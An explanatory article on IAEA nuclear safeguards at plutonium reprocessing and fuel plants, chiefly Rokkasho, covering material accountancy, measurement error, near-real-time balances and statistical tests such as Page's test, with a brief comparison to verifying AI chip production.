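# IAEA continuous safeguards at nuclear fuel plants, and what they offer for verifying chip production

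## What inspectors verify at plants that process plutonium

Nuclear safeguards are the checks the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to verify that countries do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. In most countries, the agency's mandate comes from the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires every party without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all the nuclear material in its peaceful programme. Some of the hardest work under that mandate is at a few plants that dissolve spent reactor fuel, extract the plutonium and make new fuel from it.

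Under safeguards, a state tells the IAEA what nuclear material it holds, where and in what form, and reports any changes. Inspectors compare this declaration with their own measurements and observations. Inside a declared plant, they have the fairly narrow task of checking whether the plant receives, holds and ships what the operator says it does, and whether it runs as described. A state could also leave material, or a whole plant, out of its declaration. The IAEA uses other tools to look for such omissions, and even a flawless inspection of one plant would not reveal a secret one elsewhere. In its *Safeguards Glossary*, the IAEA (2022) therefore offers "credible assurances" and says that absolute assurance is impossible. It also counts on deterrence, since a state that expects early detection has less reason to cheat.

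### Counting fuel and measuring it

At a power reactor the material comes in fuel assemblies, solid objects that an inspector can count and identify, so inspectors can verify the inventory again if surveillance fails. They did this at Fukushima Daiichi, where the blackout after the March 2011 earthquake disabled the surveillance cameras over the site's shared spent-fuel pool and inspectors could no longer be sure that nobody had moved anything. According to the Nuclear Regulation Authority's *Comprehensive Summary of Safeguards in Japan* (2019), inspectors had verified all 6,375 assemblies again by July 2012, after workers restored the fuel-handling machine.

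At a reprocessing plant, machines shear the spent fuel into pieces and dissolve it in acid, and solvents then separate the plutonium and uranium from the highly radioactive waste. From the dissolver onward, inspectors no longer have items with serial numbers to count. To find how much plutonium a tank contains, someone has to measure the volume of liquid, draw a sample, find its plutonium concentration and multiply the volume by the concentration, and each step can add error. Some plutonium also stays behind in pipes and vessels, where it is called holdup, and some leaves with the chopped metal cladding. Specialists call a plant where the material is loose and has to be measured a bulk-handling plant. The term also covers plants that press plutonium and uranium powder into fuel pellets.

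### Eight kilograms and one month

The significant quantity is one of two numbers that define what inspectors try to detect. It is the approximate amount of material at which the IAEA can no longer rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. For plutonium it is 8 kilograms. This differs from the critical mass of a bomb because it allows for losses in conversion and manufacture.

The reprocessing plant at Rokkasho, in northern Japan, is designed to process 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, measured as heavy metal (mostly uranium). The Nuclear Regulation Authority estimates that this fuel contains about 8 tonnes of plutonium. A significant quantity is eight kilograms, so about a thousand pass through the plant each year, and each is about 0.1 percent of the flow. *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009), a review for the US Department of Energy by a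 specialist at Oak Ridge National Laboratory and a consultant, reports that the designers of Rokkasho's safeguards knew from the start that their measurements were not sensitive enough to detect the loss of one significant quantity statistically at a commercial-scale plant. Much of what they built around the measurements was a response to this limitation.

The IAEA also sets a timeliness goal, the time within which it aims to detect the diversion of a significant quantity. For separated plutonium, the goal is one month. The agency's rule, quoted in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, is that detection time "should correspond approximately to estimated conversion times", meaning the time a state would need to turn diverted material into the metal parts of a weapon. The IAEA estimates these times for the worst case, in which the workshops exist, the staff have practised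 on substitute metals, and the rest of the device is ready. Conversion would then take 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, one to three weeks for plutonium oxide or nitrate, and one to three months for plutonium in spent fuel.

The one-month detection time is longer than the one to three weeks needed to turn the plutonium into weapon components, so a fully prepared state could in principle have its components before inspectors finished the check that would expose the loss. How much this matters depends on whether the state's preparations elsewhere in the country would be detected. The IAEA has allowed for longer detection times in states where it has found no sign of undeclared nuclear activity, a finding it has repeated for Japan every year since 2003.

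Someone could divert 8 kilograms of plutonium at once (abrupt diversion) or about 22 grams a day for a year (protracted diversion). The monthly check is meant to catch abrupt diversion, while protracted diversion should show up in the material balance over a longer period. To hide either, an operator could overstate what the plant shipped or discarded, understate what it received, borrow material from another site while inspectors are present, or interfere with their cameras. At a plant that handles material in bulk rather than as countable items, the operator could also keep the diversion small enough to pass for measurement error.

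Inspectors first divide the plant into material balance areas. For each area, the operator measures all the nuclear material that enters, leaves and remains, and the difference between the books and the measurements is the material unaccounted for. The inspectors verify the operator's measurements in two ways. Non-destructive assay measures the radiation the material emits, so it is quick and needs no sample. Destructive analysis uses up a sample in chemical or mass-spectrometric measurements at a laboratory, which takes longer but is usually more accurate.

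Inspectors can't measure everything all the time, so they use seals, cameras and radiation detectors to cover the intervals between measurements. This is called containment and surveillance. It provides continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record that nobody has altered an item or a measurement since an inspector last verified it. Earlier measurements remain valid as long as the record is unbroken. If it breaks, as it did at Fukushima, inspectors have to measure again, and in a plant full of moving liquid, the batch they measured before may no longer exist.

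### West Valley, Karlsruhe and Tokai

The IAEA first inspected a reprocessing plant in 1969, at West Valley in New York State. The United States had volunteered fuel from two reactors as a test case, and the agency followed it from manufacture through irradiation to reprocessing. During the two processing campaigns, the inspectors lived near the plant and came in for the important measurements. They mostly watched the operator's staff work and recorded their own readings from the operator's instruments.

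Much of the method came from commercial practice. The West Valley plant processed fuel for utilities, whose final bill depended on how much material the plant recovered. The utilities therefore sent agents to witness the measurements, and over time those agents began taking diluted samples to their own laboratories. Ehinger and Johnson see this as the pattern for the IAEA's later practice of analysing samples independently. They also draw a warning from West Valley. The plant was already running when the inspectors arrived, so the inspectors had no say in its design and had few measurements independent of the operator.

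The pilot plant at Karlsruhe in West Germany, which operated from 1971 to 1990, processed about 30 tonnes of fuel and 300 kilograms of plutonium a year. Although it was small, it ran continuously, so the IAEA had to keep inspectors on duty or on call around the clock. Pen recorders traced the tank levels on paper strips, which let inspectors see at a glance what the plant was doing. This became harder once the data moved into digital systems. The inspectors logged events from the charts of 25 tanks. These charts were the operator's own data and had no protection against tampering, but anyone faking a transfer would have had to forge several matching charts. By having inspectors on site, the agency also learned that the operator was filtering its samples before analysis, so undissolved particles of fuel, possibly containing plutonium, went unmeasured.

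Japan's first reprocessing plant, at Tokai, came next, handling around 100 tonnes a year from 1978. The IAEA posted one inspector on each of three shifts and brought in more for a monthly inventory check. A programme with the United States, France and Japan tested new instruments there between 1978 and 1981. Even so, in 1987 the agency had to start an improvement plan, which listed 28 needs and took about a decade. This work showed how little the IAEA understood about the plant's operation, and how poorly equipment worked when engineers added it to a finished building. Near-real-time accountancy, in which the operator closes a material balance every few days or weeks while the plant runs, was studied at Tokai from 1978 but not used until 1991. The plant is now being decommissioned.

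### Rokkasho and the LASCAR forum

Rokkasho was to be eight times the size of Tokai, and the IAEA had no model for safeguards on that scale. Foreign governments doubted that it could manage. Between 1988 and 1992, largely with Japanese money, more than 50 specialists from France, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom, the United States, the European Commission and the IAEA met in a forum called LASCAR, short for Large Scale Reprocessing. They made recommendations in seven areas:

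1. The state should supply design information early, and the IAEA should keep verifying it throughout the life of the plant.
2. Accountancy should become more frequent and more accurate, with near-real-time balances and unattended monitoring of the process.
3. Inspectors should apply their own seals and cameras wherever possible, and two separate systems to material that is hard to reach and measure again.
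4. Independent instruments are preferable, but where space or money runs short the IAEA may use the operator's, provided it can authenticate the data.
5. Computers should collect and evaluate the data, and inspectors should have access to the operator's accounting system.
6. The inspectors should have a laboratory on the site, to save shipping costs and get results sooner.
7. The IAEA, the state and the operator should each work out what further research and development they need.

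Most of this went into the design, though some of it cost more and was technically harder than the forum had expected. The IAEA had preliminary drawings at a very early stage, but this was of limited help because it could not yet say what it needed and the operator's contracts made the design difficult to change. The Japanese built an exact copy of the tank in which the plant makes its first accurate measurement of dissolved fuel, and studied how it behaved at a demonstration facility. Only later, during trials in the plant itself, did it emerge that air bubbles from the level gauge were collecting under protective sheaths around its tubes and distorting the pressure readings. The operator cut the sheaths away at the IAEA's request, which took a great deal of money and time.

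Four organisations share the work at the site. Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited, the operator, makes the measurements and keeps the accounts that the others check. The Japan Safeguards Office, part of the Nuclear Regulation Authority, represents the state and passes operators' reports and design information to the IAEA through the foreign ministry. The Nuclear Material Control Center, a mostly publicly funded foundation with about 160 staff, checks the operators' reports and carries out most of the state's own inspections. The fourth is the IAEA, whose inspectors often work beside the Japanese ones. Since 2005 the two sides have also jointly run the laboratory at the reprocessing plant. The arrangement is delicate because the IAEA depends every day on the help of a government whose commitments it is verifying.

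### The two Rokkasho plants in late 2026

Neither of the two relevant plants at Rokkasho has entered commercial production. The reprocessing plant separates plutonium and converts it, with uranium, into mixed-oxide (MOX) powder. J-MOX, the fuel fabrication plant beside it, is meant to turn MOX powder into finished fuel assemblies, up to 130 tonnes of heavy metal a year.

On 8 June 2026 Japan Nuclear Fuel finished explaining the reprocessing plant's design and construction plan to the regulator, more than half a year behind its target. The regional daily Saitama Shimbun, in *再処理審査で原燃説明終了* (2026), still described the plant as under construction. It reported that the company needed another three to four months to prepare an amended application and that it was unclear when the review would end. A September Japan Times article, reposted by nuclear-news as *Japan aims to increase its reliance on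 nuclear power, but headwinds remain* (2026), described repeated postponements and gave no new date. J-MOX is further from completion. The company's 2024 schedule had it finishing a year after the reprocessing plant, in the fiscal year ending in March 2028.

This limits what anyone can claim for the safeguards system. Engineers and inspectors tested it at the reprocessing plant during commissioning, including trials with real spent fuel that began in 2006, but it has not been proved over years of full production. Ehinger and Johnson, writing after most of those trials, still spoke of its "anticipated success". The long operating records come from Tokai and Karlsruhe, which handled at most an eighth of Rokkasho's design throughput, and the safeguards equipment at J-MOX has not yet been used in routine production.

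People who want to verify how many advanced AI chips a country makes look at these plants because a chip plant, or fab, poses a similar problem. An outsider can't work out how many working chips a fab makes from the silicon wafers that go in, because only the maker knows the yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. An inspector would have to check the declared output inside a commercial plant full of trade secrets, without stopping production. The IAEA has worked under similar constraints since 1969, and its most elaborate attempt is at Rokkasho.

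## The material balance and its limits at high throughput

Under the scheme that Cipiti, Severynse and colleagues (2015), in *Generic Quantitative Process Monitoring and Accountability Methodology for Fuel Cycle Facilities*, describe for the Rokkasho reprocessing plant, the operator flushes out the process lines once a year, drains the plutonium into vessels it can measure and takes a physical inventory. From this it calculates the material unaccounted for, or MUF, in each material balance area:

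MUF = opening inventory + receipts − shipments − closing inventory

Suppose a plant opens the year with 300 kilograms of plutonium, receives 8,000 in dissolved fuel, sends out 7,950 as product and waste, and finds 330 at the next inventory. There should be 350 according to the records, so MUF is 20 kilograms. MUF is positive when material appears to have been lost and negative when it appears to have been gained.

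In a store of countable items, MUF should be zero, and any other value points to a mistake or diversion. In a bulk-handling plant, the IAEA expects a nonzero MUF because every term in the equation is measured, and every measurement has some error. Plutonium also sticks to equipment or ends up in scrap and waste that are hard to measure, and clerks copy numbers wrongly. An audit published in February 2005 showed a MUF of 29.6 kilograms of plutonium at Sellafield, the British reprocessing site. That is more than three significant quantities, but the operator insisted that no material had left its plants. Edwin Lyman (2005), of the Union of Concerned Scientists, recounts the episode in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* Judging the operator's claim requires knowing how large a MUF measurement error alone would have produced.

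### Why the error grows with the plant

Measurement errors can be random or systematic. Random errors make some measurements too high and others too low, so they tend to cancel over many measurements. A systematic error, such as one from a wrongly calibrated tank, stays the same over a whole series, so repeating the measurement does not reduce it.

The difference between random and systematic error matters a great deal at a large plant. Suppose 8,000 kilograms of plutonium pass through a tank in a year, in 400 batches of 20 kilograms (an invented batch size). With a random error of 1 percent, each batch is off by about 0.2 kilograms in one direction or the other. Random errors grow only with the square root of the number of batches, and the square root of 400 is 20, so the year's total is off by about 4 kilograms. With a systematic error of 1 percent, every batch is off by 0.2 kilograms in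 the same direction, so the total is off by 80 kilograms. If the plant doubles its throughput, the random error rises to less than 6 kilograms and the systematic error to 160.

Operators reduce systematic error by measuring standards of known content and correcting for the bias they find, though some unknown bias always remains. If an operator also recalibrates every month, the year's measurements contain twelve separate calibration errors that partly cancel, instead of one error that affects them all. An error that affected receipts and shipments equally would also cancel, but a reprocessing plant measures the two in different tanks and in different chemical forms.

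The significant quantity stays at 8 kilograms however large the plant is. Inspectors at any high-volume factory face the same difficulty if the amount worth hiding is a small share of the throughput and the measurement errors don't cancel.

### Where to set the alarm

Sigma MUF is the standard deviation that MUF would have if measurement error were its only cause. Analysts calculate it from the errors in the four terms of the equation. If those errors are independent, their squares add. After a flush-out, the two inventories are small compared with a year's flow, so receipts and shipments contribute most of the error. For a plant that handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and closes its balance to 1 percent, sigma MUF is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities.

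Inspectors then need a threshold above which they treat MUF as a warning. *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014) reports that the IAEA's standing advisory group recommended a 90 to 95 percent chance of detecting a diversion, with false alarms less than 5 percent of the time. If the errors are normally distributed, a threshold of about 1.65 sigma, here 132 kilograms, gives a false alarm in 5 percent of years without a diversion. A loss exactly as large as the threshold would trigger the alarm only half the time, because measurement error is as likely to push MUF down as up. For a 95 percent chance of detection, the loss has to exceed the threshold by another 1.65 sigma. The smallest loss that the yearly balance reliably detects is therefore about 3.3 sigma, which is 264 kilograms, or 33 significant quantities.

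With sigma MUF at 80 kilograms and the threshold at 132, the chances are as follows:

| Plutonium missing | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| 8 kg | 6% |
| 80 kg | 26% |
| 132 kg | 50% |
| 200 kg | 80% |
| 264 kg | 95% |

The loss of one significant quantity barely changes the odds of an alarm. Inspectors could lower the threshold, but even if they accepted a false alarm in one out of five years without diversion, the smallest loss they could reliably detect would still be about 200 kilograms. To have a 95 percent chance of detecting a loss of 8 kilograms, they would have to raise the alarm unless the balance showed an apparent gain of more than 124 kilograms, which would cause false alarms in about 94 percent of years without diversion.

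At this scale, no tolerable rate of false alarms would give the sensitivity Lyman wants, even if he was right in 2005 that the public would accept more of them for the sake of security after the attacks of 11 September 2001, as it does at airports. Frequent alarms also interrupt production and can lead operators to ignore the alarm or switch it off, according to the 2014 paper, which he co-wrote.

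An operator could divert plutonium without falsifying any records. In this method, which the IAEA calls diversion into MUF, the operator removes plutonium, keeps truthful records of what remains, and relies on sigma MUF being large enough to explain the gap. Inspectors who remeasured every container would find the operator's figures correct. Falsified records are in one way easier to deal with, because a second measurement can show that they are wrong.

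The IAEA calls unverified entries that shrink the gap, such as overstated waste or decay, "MUF tuners". A diverter could also continue for more than a year. The Citizens' Nuclear Information Center, a Japanese campaign group, points out in *Data: Japan's Separated Plutonium Inventory* that yearly MUFs can add up to more than a significant quantity even when each is below it. The IAEA tracks the running total, but a bias that persists from year to year accumulates in that total too.

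### Is 1 percent the right figure?

The IAEA publishes the measurement error it expects when a plant closes its balance, expressed as a relative standard deviation. It is 1 percent for plutonium reprocessing, the figure used in the example, and 0.5 percent for plants that make plutonium into fuel, such as MOX fabrication plants. At 0.5 percent, each tonne of plutonium a year adds 5 kilograms to sigma MUF, and the smallest loss reliably detected in one tonne is about 16 kilograms, or two significant quantities. The expected error for a separate waste store is 25 percent.

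The same 1 percent uncertainty was nearly good enough at the plants where the IAEA learned its methods. Karlsruhe, with about 300 kilograms of plutonium a year, would have had a sigma MUF of 3 kilograms and a smallest detectable loss of about 10 kilograms, close to the goal. But the plants were getting larger. *IAEA verification of materials accounting in commercial reprocessing plants*, a paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, put the largest design capacity then under safeguards at 210 tonnes of heavy metal a year, while engineers were already designing plants for 350 to 1,200 tonnes.

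Better instruments have improved on the standard, but not by enough to meet the detection goal. In 2006 Shirley Johnson, who headed the IAEA's Rokkasho safeguards project and later co-wrote the lessons-learned review with Ehinger, considered an overall uncertainty of 0.7 to 0.8 percent and acknowledged that the goal would remain far out of reach. At that uncertainty, the smallest loss that can be reliably detected over a year is still 185 to 211 kilograms. To detect a loss of 8 kilograms, the Rokkasho reprocessing plant would need to reduce the uncertainty in its yearly balance to about 0.03 percent, roughly one-thirtieth of the standard.

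### Miller's argument and Lyman's restatement

Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made this case in a 1990 paper for the Nuclear Control Institute, a non-proliferation group in Washington. According to Lyman, Miller compared the significant quantity with a 1 percent measurement error on a year's flow at a plant of Rokkasho's size, and put the smallest reliably detectable loss at 246 kilograms. This figure is lower than 264 because it implies a throughput of about 7.5 tonnes. Miller added that plutonium left in chopped cladding and other waste, where instruments measured it poorly, would widen the cumulative gap.

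Miller got the formula from the IAEA, which multiplied 3.29 by the measurement uncertainty and the throughput to estimate what accountancy could be expected to detect at a given plant. The agency used the result to set a relaxed target, the "accountancy verification goal". It left this target out of the inspection criteria it issued in 1991, although the underlying measurement errors remained. Some people saw the removal as a move towards stricter standards, while Lyman suspected that it also hid an embarrassing number.

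Miller's arithmetic is hard to fault, but his premise that the detection goals are a fair test of whether safeguards work is contestable. He defended it by arguing that the credibility of the international system depends on meeting its own goals, and that national accounting has to be strict enough to deter both governments and thieves inside the plant.

Fifteen years later, Lyman concluded that little had improved, mainly because the IAEA's expected uncertainty for reprocessing was still 1 percent in 2001. That is weak evidence of how well plants measure, because the IAEA set its expected uncertainties in the 1970s from operating experience and has not changed them since (they are the same in its 2022 glossary). It keeps a separate list of targets for individual measurements, which it updates regularly. Johnson's 0.7 to 0.8 percent is the better guide, and it suggests modest progress.

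Lyman has stronger evidence from Thorp, a reprocessing plant at Sellafield. A pipe broke that fed one of the two tanks used to measure incoming fuel, and about 83 cubic metres of dissolved fuel leaked out, containing some 190 kilograms of plutonium. The first sign came about eight months later, in March 2005, when the plant's safeguards department noticed that the amounts measured did not match the amounts shipped. Staff confirmed the leak a month after that. The accountants did find a leak that the safety sensors, several of them faulty, had missed. But they took most of a year to notice a loss of more than twenty significant quantities that nobody was trying to hide. European inspectors, who worked to the same one-month detection goal as the IAEA, apparently did no better.

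In 2014, Kuperman and colleagues concluded from this record that governments should not allow new or larger plants of this kind until safeguards can meet their stated goals.

### The missing 206 kilograms at Tokai

In January 2003 the Japanese government disclosed that the Tokai reprocessing plant had accumulated a shortfall of 206 kilograms of plutonium since it began operating in 1977, as The Japan Times reported in *Plutonium extracted from spent fuel is 206 kg short* (2003). The shortfall was more than 25 significant quantities, and about 3 percent of the roughly 6.9 tonnes the plant had extracted.

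The shortfall was a cumulative shipper-receiver difference, not MUF. The reactor's owner uses a computer code to calculate the plutonium in its spent fuel from how the fuel burned, and the reprocessing plant makes the first measurement after dissolving the fuel. The two figures can differ because plutonium was stolen on the way, because the calculation was inaccurate, or because some plutonium never reached the measuring tank.

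Japan's science ministry published a corrected account on 1 April 2003, after a joint investigation with the IAEA and the operator. It divided the 206 kilograms as follows:

- 106 kilograms had bypassed the measuring tank. The plant filtered undissolved residue out of the fuel solution, and when the operator washed the filters, the washings carried plutonium straight into the tanks for high-level liquid waste.
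- 29 kilograms had decayed radioactively between leaving the reactor and being measured. The accounts had allowed for decay only since 1994.
- 12 kilograms had stuck to the chopped cladding. The operator estimated this with a neutron detector it had developed with Los Alamos.
- 59 kilograms remained unexplained. The ministry called this reasonable given the errors in measurement and calculation, since it was about 0.9 percent of all the plutonium processed, and the IAEA confirmed the corrected figures.

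In *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003), The Japan Times reported that the ministry blamed a computational error. That explanation understates the problem, because more than half of the 206 kilograms was real plutonium in waste that the accounts had not properly covered.

Lyman doubted that anyone could know the amounts so exactly when plutonium in cladding and liquid waste is so hard to measure. His doubt is reasonable, because the ministry gave no margin of error for any of its figures. If the liquid waste was measured only as well as the IAEA expects of a waste store, the 106 kilograms would have a standard deviation of about 26 kilograms. An operator could also manipulate the corrections for waste and decay to make the balance close, so their reliability depends on how well they are checked.

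The liquid waste did have such a check. *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms*, from UN News, reports that the IAEA agreed with Japan in 1996 to take random samples from the waste tanks, and in 1998 told the Japanese authorities that its results differed from the operator's declarations. This makes the main part of the explanation fairly believable. However, the accounts were corrected five years after the IAEA's finding, under a system whose detection goals are measured in months. The ministry itself said the delay called for reflection.

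Accountancy can show that the last 59 kilograms are consistent with measurement error, but it can't rule out that someone took 8 of them. When the ministry explained why the IAEA saw no risk of diversion, it also cited seals and cameras, inspections, checks of the plant's design and visits to look for undeclared activities.

Ehinger and Johnson report that the differences in the Tokai data contained biases specific to each type of reactor. They say the IAEA responded with a method that compares the fuel manufacturer's data with the reprocessing plant's measurements and leaves out the reactor's unverifiable figures.

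### What the designers' reply concedes

The people who designed Rokkasho's safeguards did not dispute this arithmetic. Johnson's *The Safeguards at Reprocessing Plants under a Fissile Material (Cutoff) Treaty* (2009) repeats it and gives an uncertainty of 80 kilograms as the reason the IAEA needs additional measures. The designers' answer was to verify that the plant operates as declared, as well as how much plutonium it contains. Besides using the frequent balances, instruments and cameras that LASCAR had recommended, inspectors take random samples, visit at short notice and see selected operating records. The operator is to declare what its waste streams should contain, including marker elements such as curium and americium, so that a change in the process would show up in a sample. To steal 8 kilograms, someone has to divert a flow, fill a container and get it out of the building, and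 any of these acts may leave a trace even when the missing amount is too small to show in the balance.

The designers accept Miller's numbers but reject his premise that accountancy must meet the IAEA's goals alone. They have the better case, because the goals don't require that, and every large plant would fail a test that only a 0.03 percent balance could pass, whatever else its inspectors did. But relying on other measures means giving up a calculated probability of detection. An inspector can state the probability that a material balance will detect a given loss, but a camera or a surprise visit has no standard deviation from which to calculate one. The claim that the whole system would detect the loss of 8 kilograms within a month therefore rests on judgement about which routes out of the plant it covers. Kuperman and colleagues object that seals and cameras can't cover many parts of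 a reprocessing plant, with its mass of pipes, valves and pumps. They also say that the complementary measures had not been implemented, which goes too far, since Ehinger and Johnson had listed dozens of installed systems five years earlier.

The added measures also depend on accountancy more than the reply suggests. If a seal or camera fails on a single closed tank, inspectors can remeasure the tank effectively, because the error on one tank is small. If the solution has already moved on, they have to rely on the material balance for the whole area.

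The other concession concerns political cooperation. Lyman quotes members of the Rokkasho team saying that the most important factor in their success was "the open and full cooperation between all parties". Japan gave inspectors access to the design, the laboratory and the operating records. A government that wanted to divert plutonium would have strong reason to restrict that access, and inspectors who could see less of the plant at work would have to rely more on the yearly balance.

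## Near-real-time accountancy

Near-real-time accountancy (NRTA) addresses the lateness and large error of the yearly balance. The operator closes balances frequently while the plant runs, and analysts test the series for signs of a loss. The IAEA's definition, quoted in Kikuchi's *Strengthening Nuclear Security System Against Insider Theft of Nuclear Material* (2017), also requires the operator to estimate any plutonium it cannot measure and give the uncertainty of the estimate.

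A balance over a short period has a smaller error because less plutonium has flowed through the plant. *Overview Report of the International Workshop on the Near-Real-Time Accountancy Measure* (Gupta, 1983) gives figures for a model plant somewhat larger than Rokkasho, with 50 kilograms of plutonium entering each day and about 555 kilograms in process. Each inventory measurement has a random error of 2.1 kilograms, and the flow measurement has a systematic error of about 0.5 kilograms a day. The standard deviation of a one-day balance is then about 3 kilograms, nearly all from the opening and closing inventories. Over ten days the systematic error adds up to about 5 kilograms, which raises the standard deviation to about 6 kilograms.

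By the 3.3-sigma rule, a single ten-day balance at this plant would reliably reveal a loss of about 20 kilograms, or two and a half significant quantities. For a yearly balance at Rokkasho, the loss would have to be 264 kilograms. But the workshop made two generous assumptions, that the unmeasured plutonium stays constant and that systematic errors in the opening and closing inventories cancel.

### One cycle

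The contents of a running plant change from minute to minute, so the operator sets a cutoff time to which every figure refers. In the procedure that Ehinger and Johnson describe for the Rokkasho reprocessing plant, the cutoff comes when most of the plutonium is in tanks that inspectors can check and as little as possible is in pipes, pumps and columns.

The operator then declares how much plutonium each vessel held at that moment. It has to do this almost immediately, even if some of the figures come from process-control instruments rather than the laboratory. The inspectors should withhold their own measurements until they have the declaration, so that the operator cannot adjust its figures to match.

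Inspectors verify the declaration by comparing it with level and density readings from the tanks and by having samples from randomly chosen tanks analysed for plutonium.

Two kinds of equipment at Rokkasho are too changeable to measure directly. In a pulsed column, acid solution and solvent flow past each other while pressure pulses mix them, so the plutonium concentration varies along the column. The evaporator, which concentrates the plutonium solution, also runs continuously. Engineers at Barnwell, a reprocessing plant in South Carolina, estimated the contents of a column from three measured concentrations:

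H = H_f × C_f + H_p × C_p + H_w × C_w

Here C_f, C_p and C_w are the concentrations in the feed, product and waste streams, and the three constants on the right come from experiments and engineering models of that column. Rokkasho's operator built scale models of its extraction equipment and its evaporator to develop and check such formulas.

These estimates can be fairly rough. In the workshop's model plant, only about 30 of the 555 kilograms were in equipment where nobody could measure them, so a 10 percent error would be about 3 kilograms. But that is still more than a third of a significant quantity, and a drop in the estimate looks the same in the balance as a loss of material.

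Once the inventory is settled, the analyst calculates MUF for the period, divides it by its standard deviation and adds the result to the series. The closing inventory becomes the opening inventory of the next cycle.

The cycle has two gaps, one of which is upstream of the input tank. Plutonium is first measured accurately in that tank, so the balance cannot show plutonium that disappears before reaching it. The pipe that broke at Thorp was upstream of the tank.

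The other gap is that level and density readings measure the liquid and not the plutonium in it. *Hybrid Statistical Testing for Nuclear Material Accounting Data and/or Process Monitoring Data* (Burr, Hamada and colleagues, 2015) reports that Thorp's operator measured plutonium concentration too seldom to close a full balance even once a week. Between full balances, the operator used roughly daily ones that inferred the concentration from density. Someone could replace solution in a tank at rest with another liquid of the same density without changing such a balance. If the swap took no more than a day, concentrations downstream could be back to normal before the next monthly samples.

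### Why Rokkasho checks every ten days

*Evaluation and development plan of NRTA measurement methods*, an early study for the Rokkasho reprocessing plant, assumed one balance a month, in line with the timeliness goal. The plant's automatic pneumatic sampling system made this impractical because it follows a programmed sequence and can draw from only a few vessels at once. By the time it reaches the last tank, solution from the first may have moved, so the same plutonium could be sampled twice or not at all. The operator planned and simulated the procedure at length, but the system was still too inflexible for the simultaneous sampling the IAEA wanted. At a monthly cutoff, inspectors could not take enough random samples to verify the inventory.

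The IAEA therefore spread the work over about three checks a month, each needing fewer samples. Suppose the operator has falsified the record of one tank's contents, and each check has a 40 percent chance of sampling that tank. The chance that at least one of three checks samples it is 78 percent, provided the tanks are chosen independently each time and the falsification lasts all month. If the operator falsifies the record for only one check, the chance is 40 percent.

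### Testing a series

A loss too small to stand out in one balance may still show up if it recurs. If inspectors compared each of 36 balances a year with the 1.65-sigma threshold, they would have an 84 percent chance of at least one false alarm that year. Burr and colleagues give 5 percent a year as the conventional false-alarm probability. To stay at 5 percent, inspectors would have to raise the threshold to about 3 sigma, and more real losses would fall below it.

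Sequential tests get around this by combining each new balance with earlier ones. The best known is Page's test, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954 for inspecting factory output. It keeps a running score:

S(i) = max(0, S(i−1) + x(i) − k)

In this formula, x(i) is the latest balance divided by its standard deviation, and k is an allowance subtracted every time, which tends to keep ordinary fluctuations from accumulating in S. An alarm sounds when S exceeds a threshold h. S cannot fall below zero, so a long run of apparent gains cannot hide a later loss. Analysts usually set k at 0.5, which suits detecting a steady loss of about one standard deviation per balance.

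With k = 0.5 and h = 3, six balances might go like this:

| Balance | x | Calculation | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0 + 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, set to 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0 + 0.9 − 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 0.4 + 1.4 − 0.5 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 1.3 + 0.7 − 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.5 + 1.6 − 0.5 | 2.6 |
| 6 | 1.1 | 2.6 + 1.1 − 0.5 | 3.2 |

The alarm sounds at the sixth balance, although none of the six values exceeds 1.65.

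Statisticians describe the false-alarm rate of such a test by its average run length, which SAS's software documentation defines as the expected number of samples before a signal. With these settings and no loss, the average run length is about 118 balances. At one balance every ten days, that means a false alarm roughly every three years, or about a one in four chance in any given year. To meet the 5 percent convention, inspectors would have to raise h to about 4.7. A steady loss of one standard deviation per balance would then take about ten balances to trigger the alarm instead of about six, delaying detection by more than a month at ten-day intervals.

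### Why successive balances are linked

The false-alarm rate holds only if the values are independent, and raw balances are not, because each period's closing inventory is also the next period's opening inventory. If the operator measures that inventory too low, the first balance shows a false loss and the second shows a false gain of the same size.

Suppose inventories are the only source of error, and each has a standard deviation of 2 kilograms. A single balance then has a standard deviation of 2.8 kilograms. If the first balance shows a loss of 3 kilograms, on average half of that comes from a closing inventory measured too low, so the best forecast for the second balance is a gain of 1.5 kilograms. If the second balance shows a loss of 1 kilogram, that is 2.5 kilograms worse than forecast. The difference between balance and forecast has a standard deviation of 2.45 kilograms, so the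 test value is 2.5 / 2.45, or about 1.0. Without the correction, the test value would be 1 / 2.8, or less than 0.4.

Analysts do this for the whole series, forecasting each balance from all the earlier ones. The result is called SITMUF, for standardised, independently transformed MUF. If the errors are known correctly, the transformed values are independent, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one.

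Systematic errors link balances in the opposite way. A miscalibrated input tank adds the same bias each time, so successive balances resemble each other. After enough balances, the forecast includes most of the bias, and the transformation removes it. But a diversion that began with the first balance and continued at a constant rate would look much the same, so the transformation would remove much of that too.

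The forecast depends on a covariance matrix, a table of how large the error in each balance is and how strongly it is correlated with the errors in the others. Burr and Hamada, in *Revisiting Statistical Aspects of Nuclear Material Accounting* (2013), examined the effect of uncertainty in this matrix, and Burr and Hamada (2014) tried a second kind of residual series alongside SITMUF. An inaccurate matrix can change the results substantially. If the operator in the worked example had overstated its measurement errors by a third, every standardised balance would shrink by a quarter, and S would reach only 1.8 at the sixth balance. An operator planning a diversion would therefore have a reason to exaggerate its measurement errors.

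### Abrupt and protracted loss

Comparing two simple tests shows why no single test is best for every loss. Both cover a year of 36 independent balances, and each has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm over the year. The first test compares each balance separately with a threshold of about 3 sigma. The second adds up all 36 balances and checks the total once, at the end of the year.

If the plant loses four standard deviations' worth of plutonium in one balance period, testing each balance separately detects the loss about 85 percent of the time. Testing the yearly total detects it only 16 percent of the time, because the errors of the other 35 balances obscure the loss. If the plant loses a quarter of a standard deviation in every period, testing the yearly total detects the loss 44 percent of the time and testing each balance separately detects it 11 percent of the time. In both cases,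 the detection rate of Page's test is between those of the other two methods.

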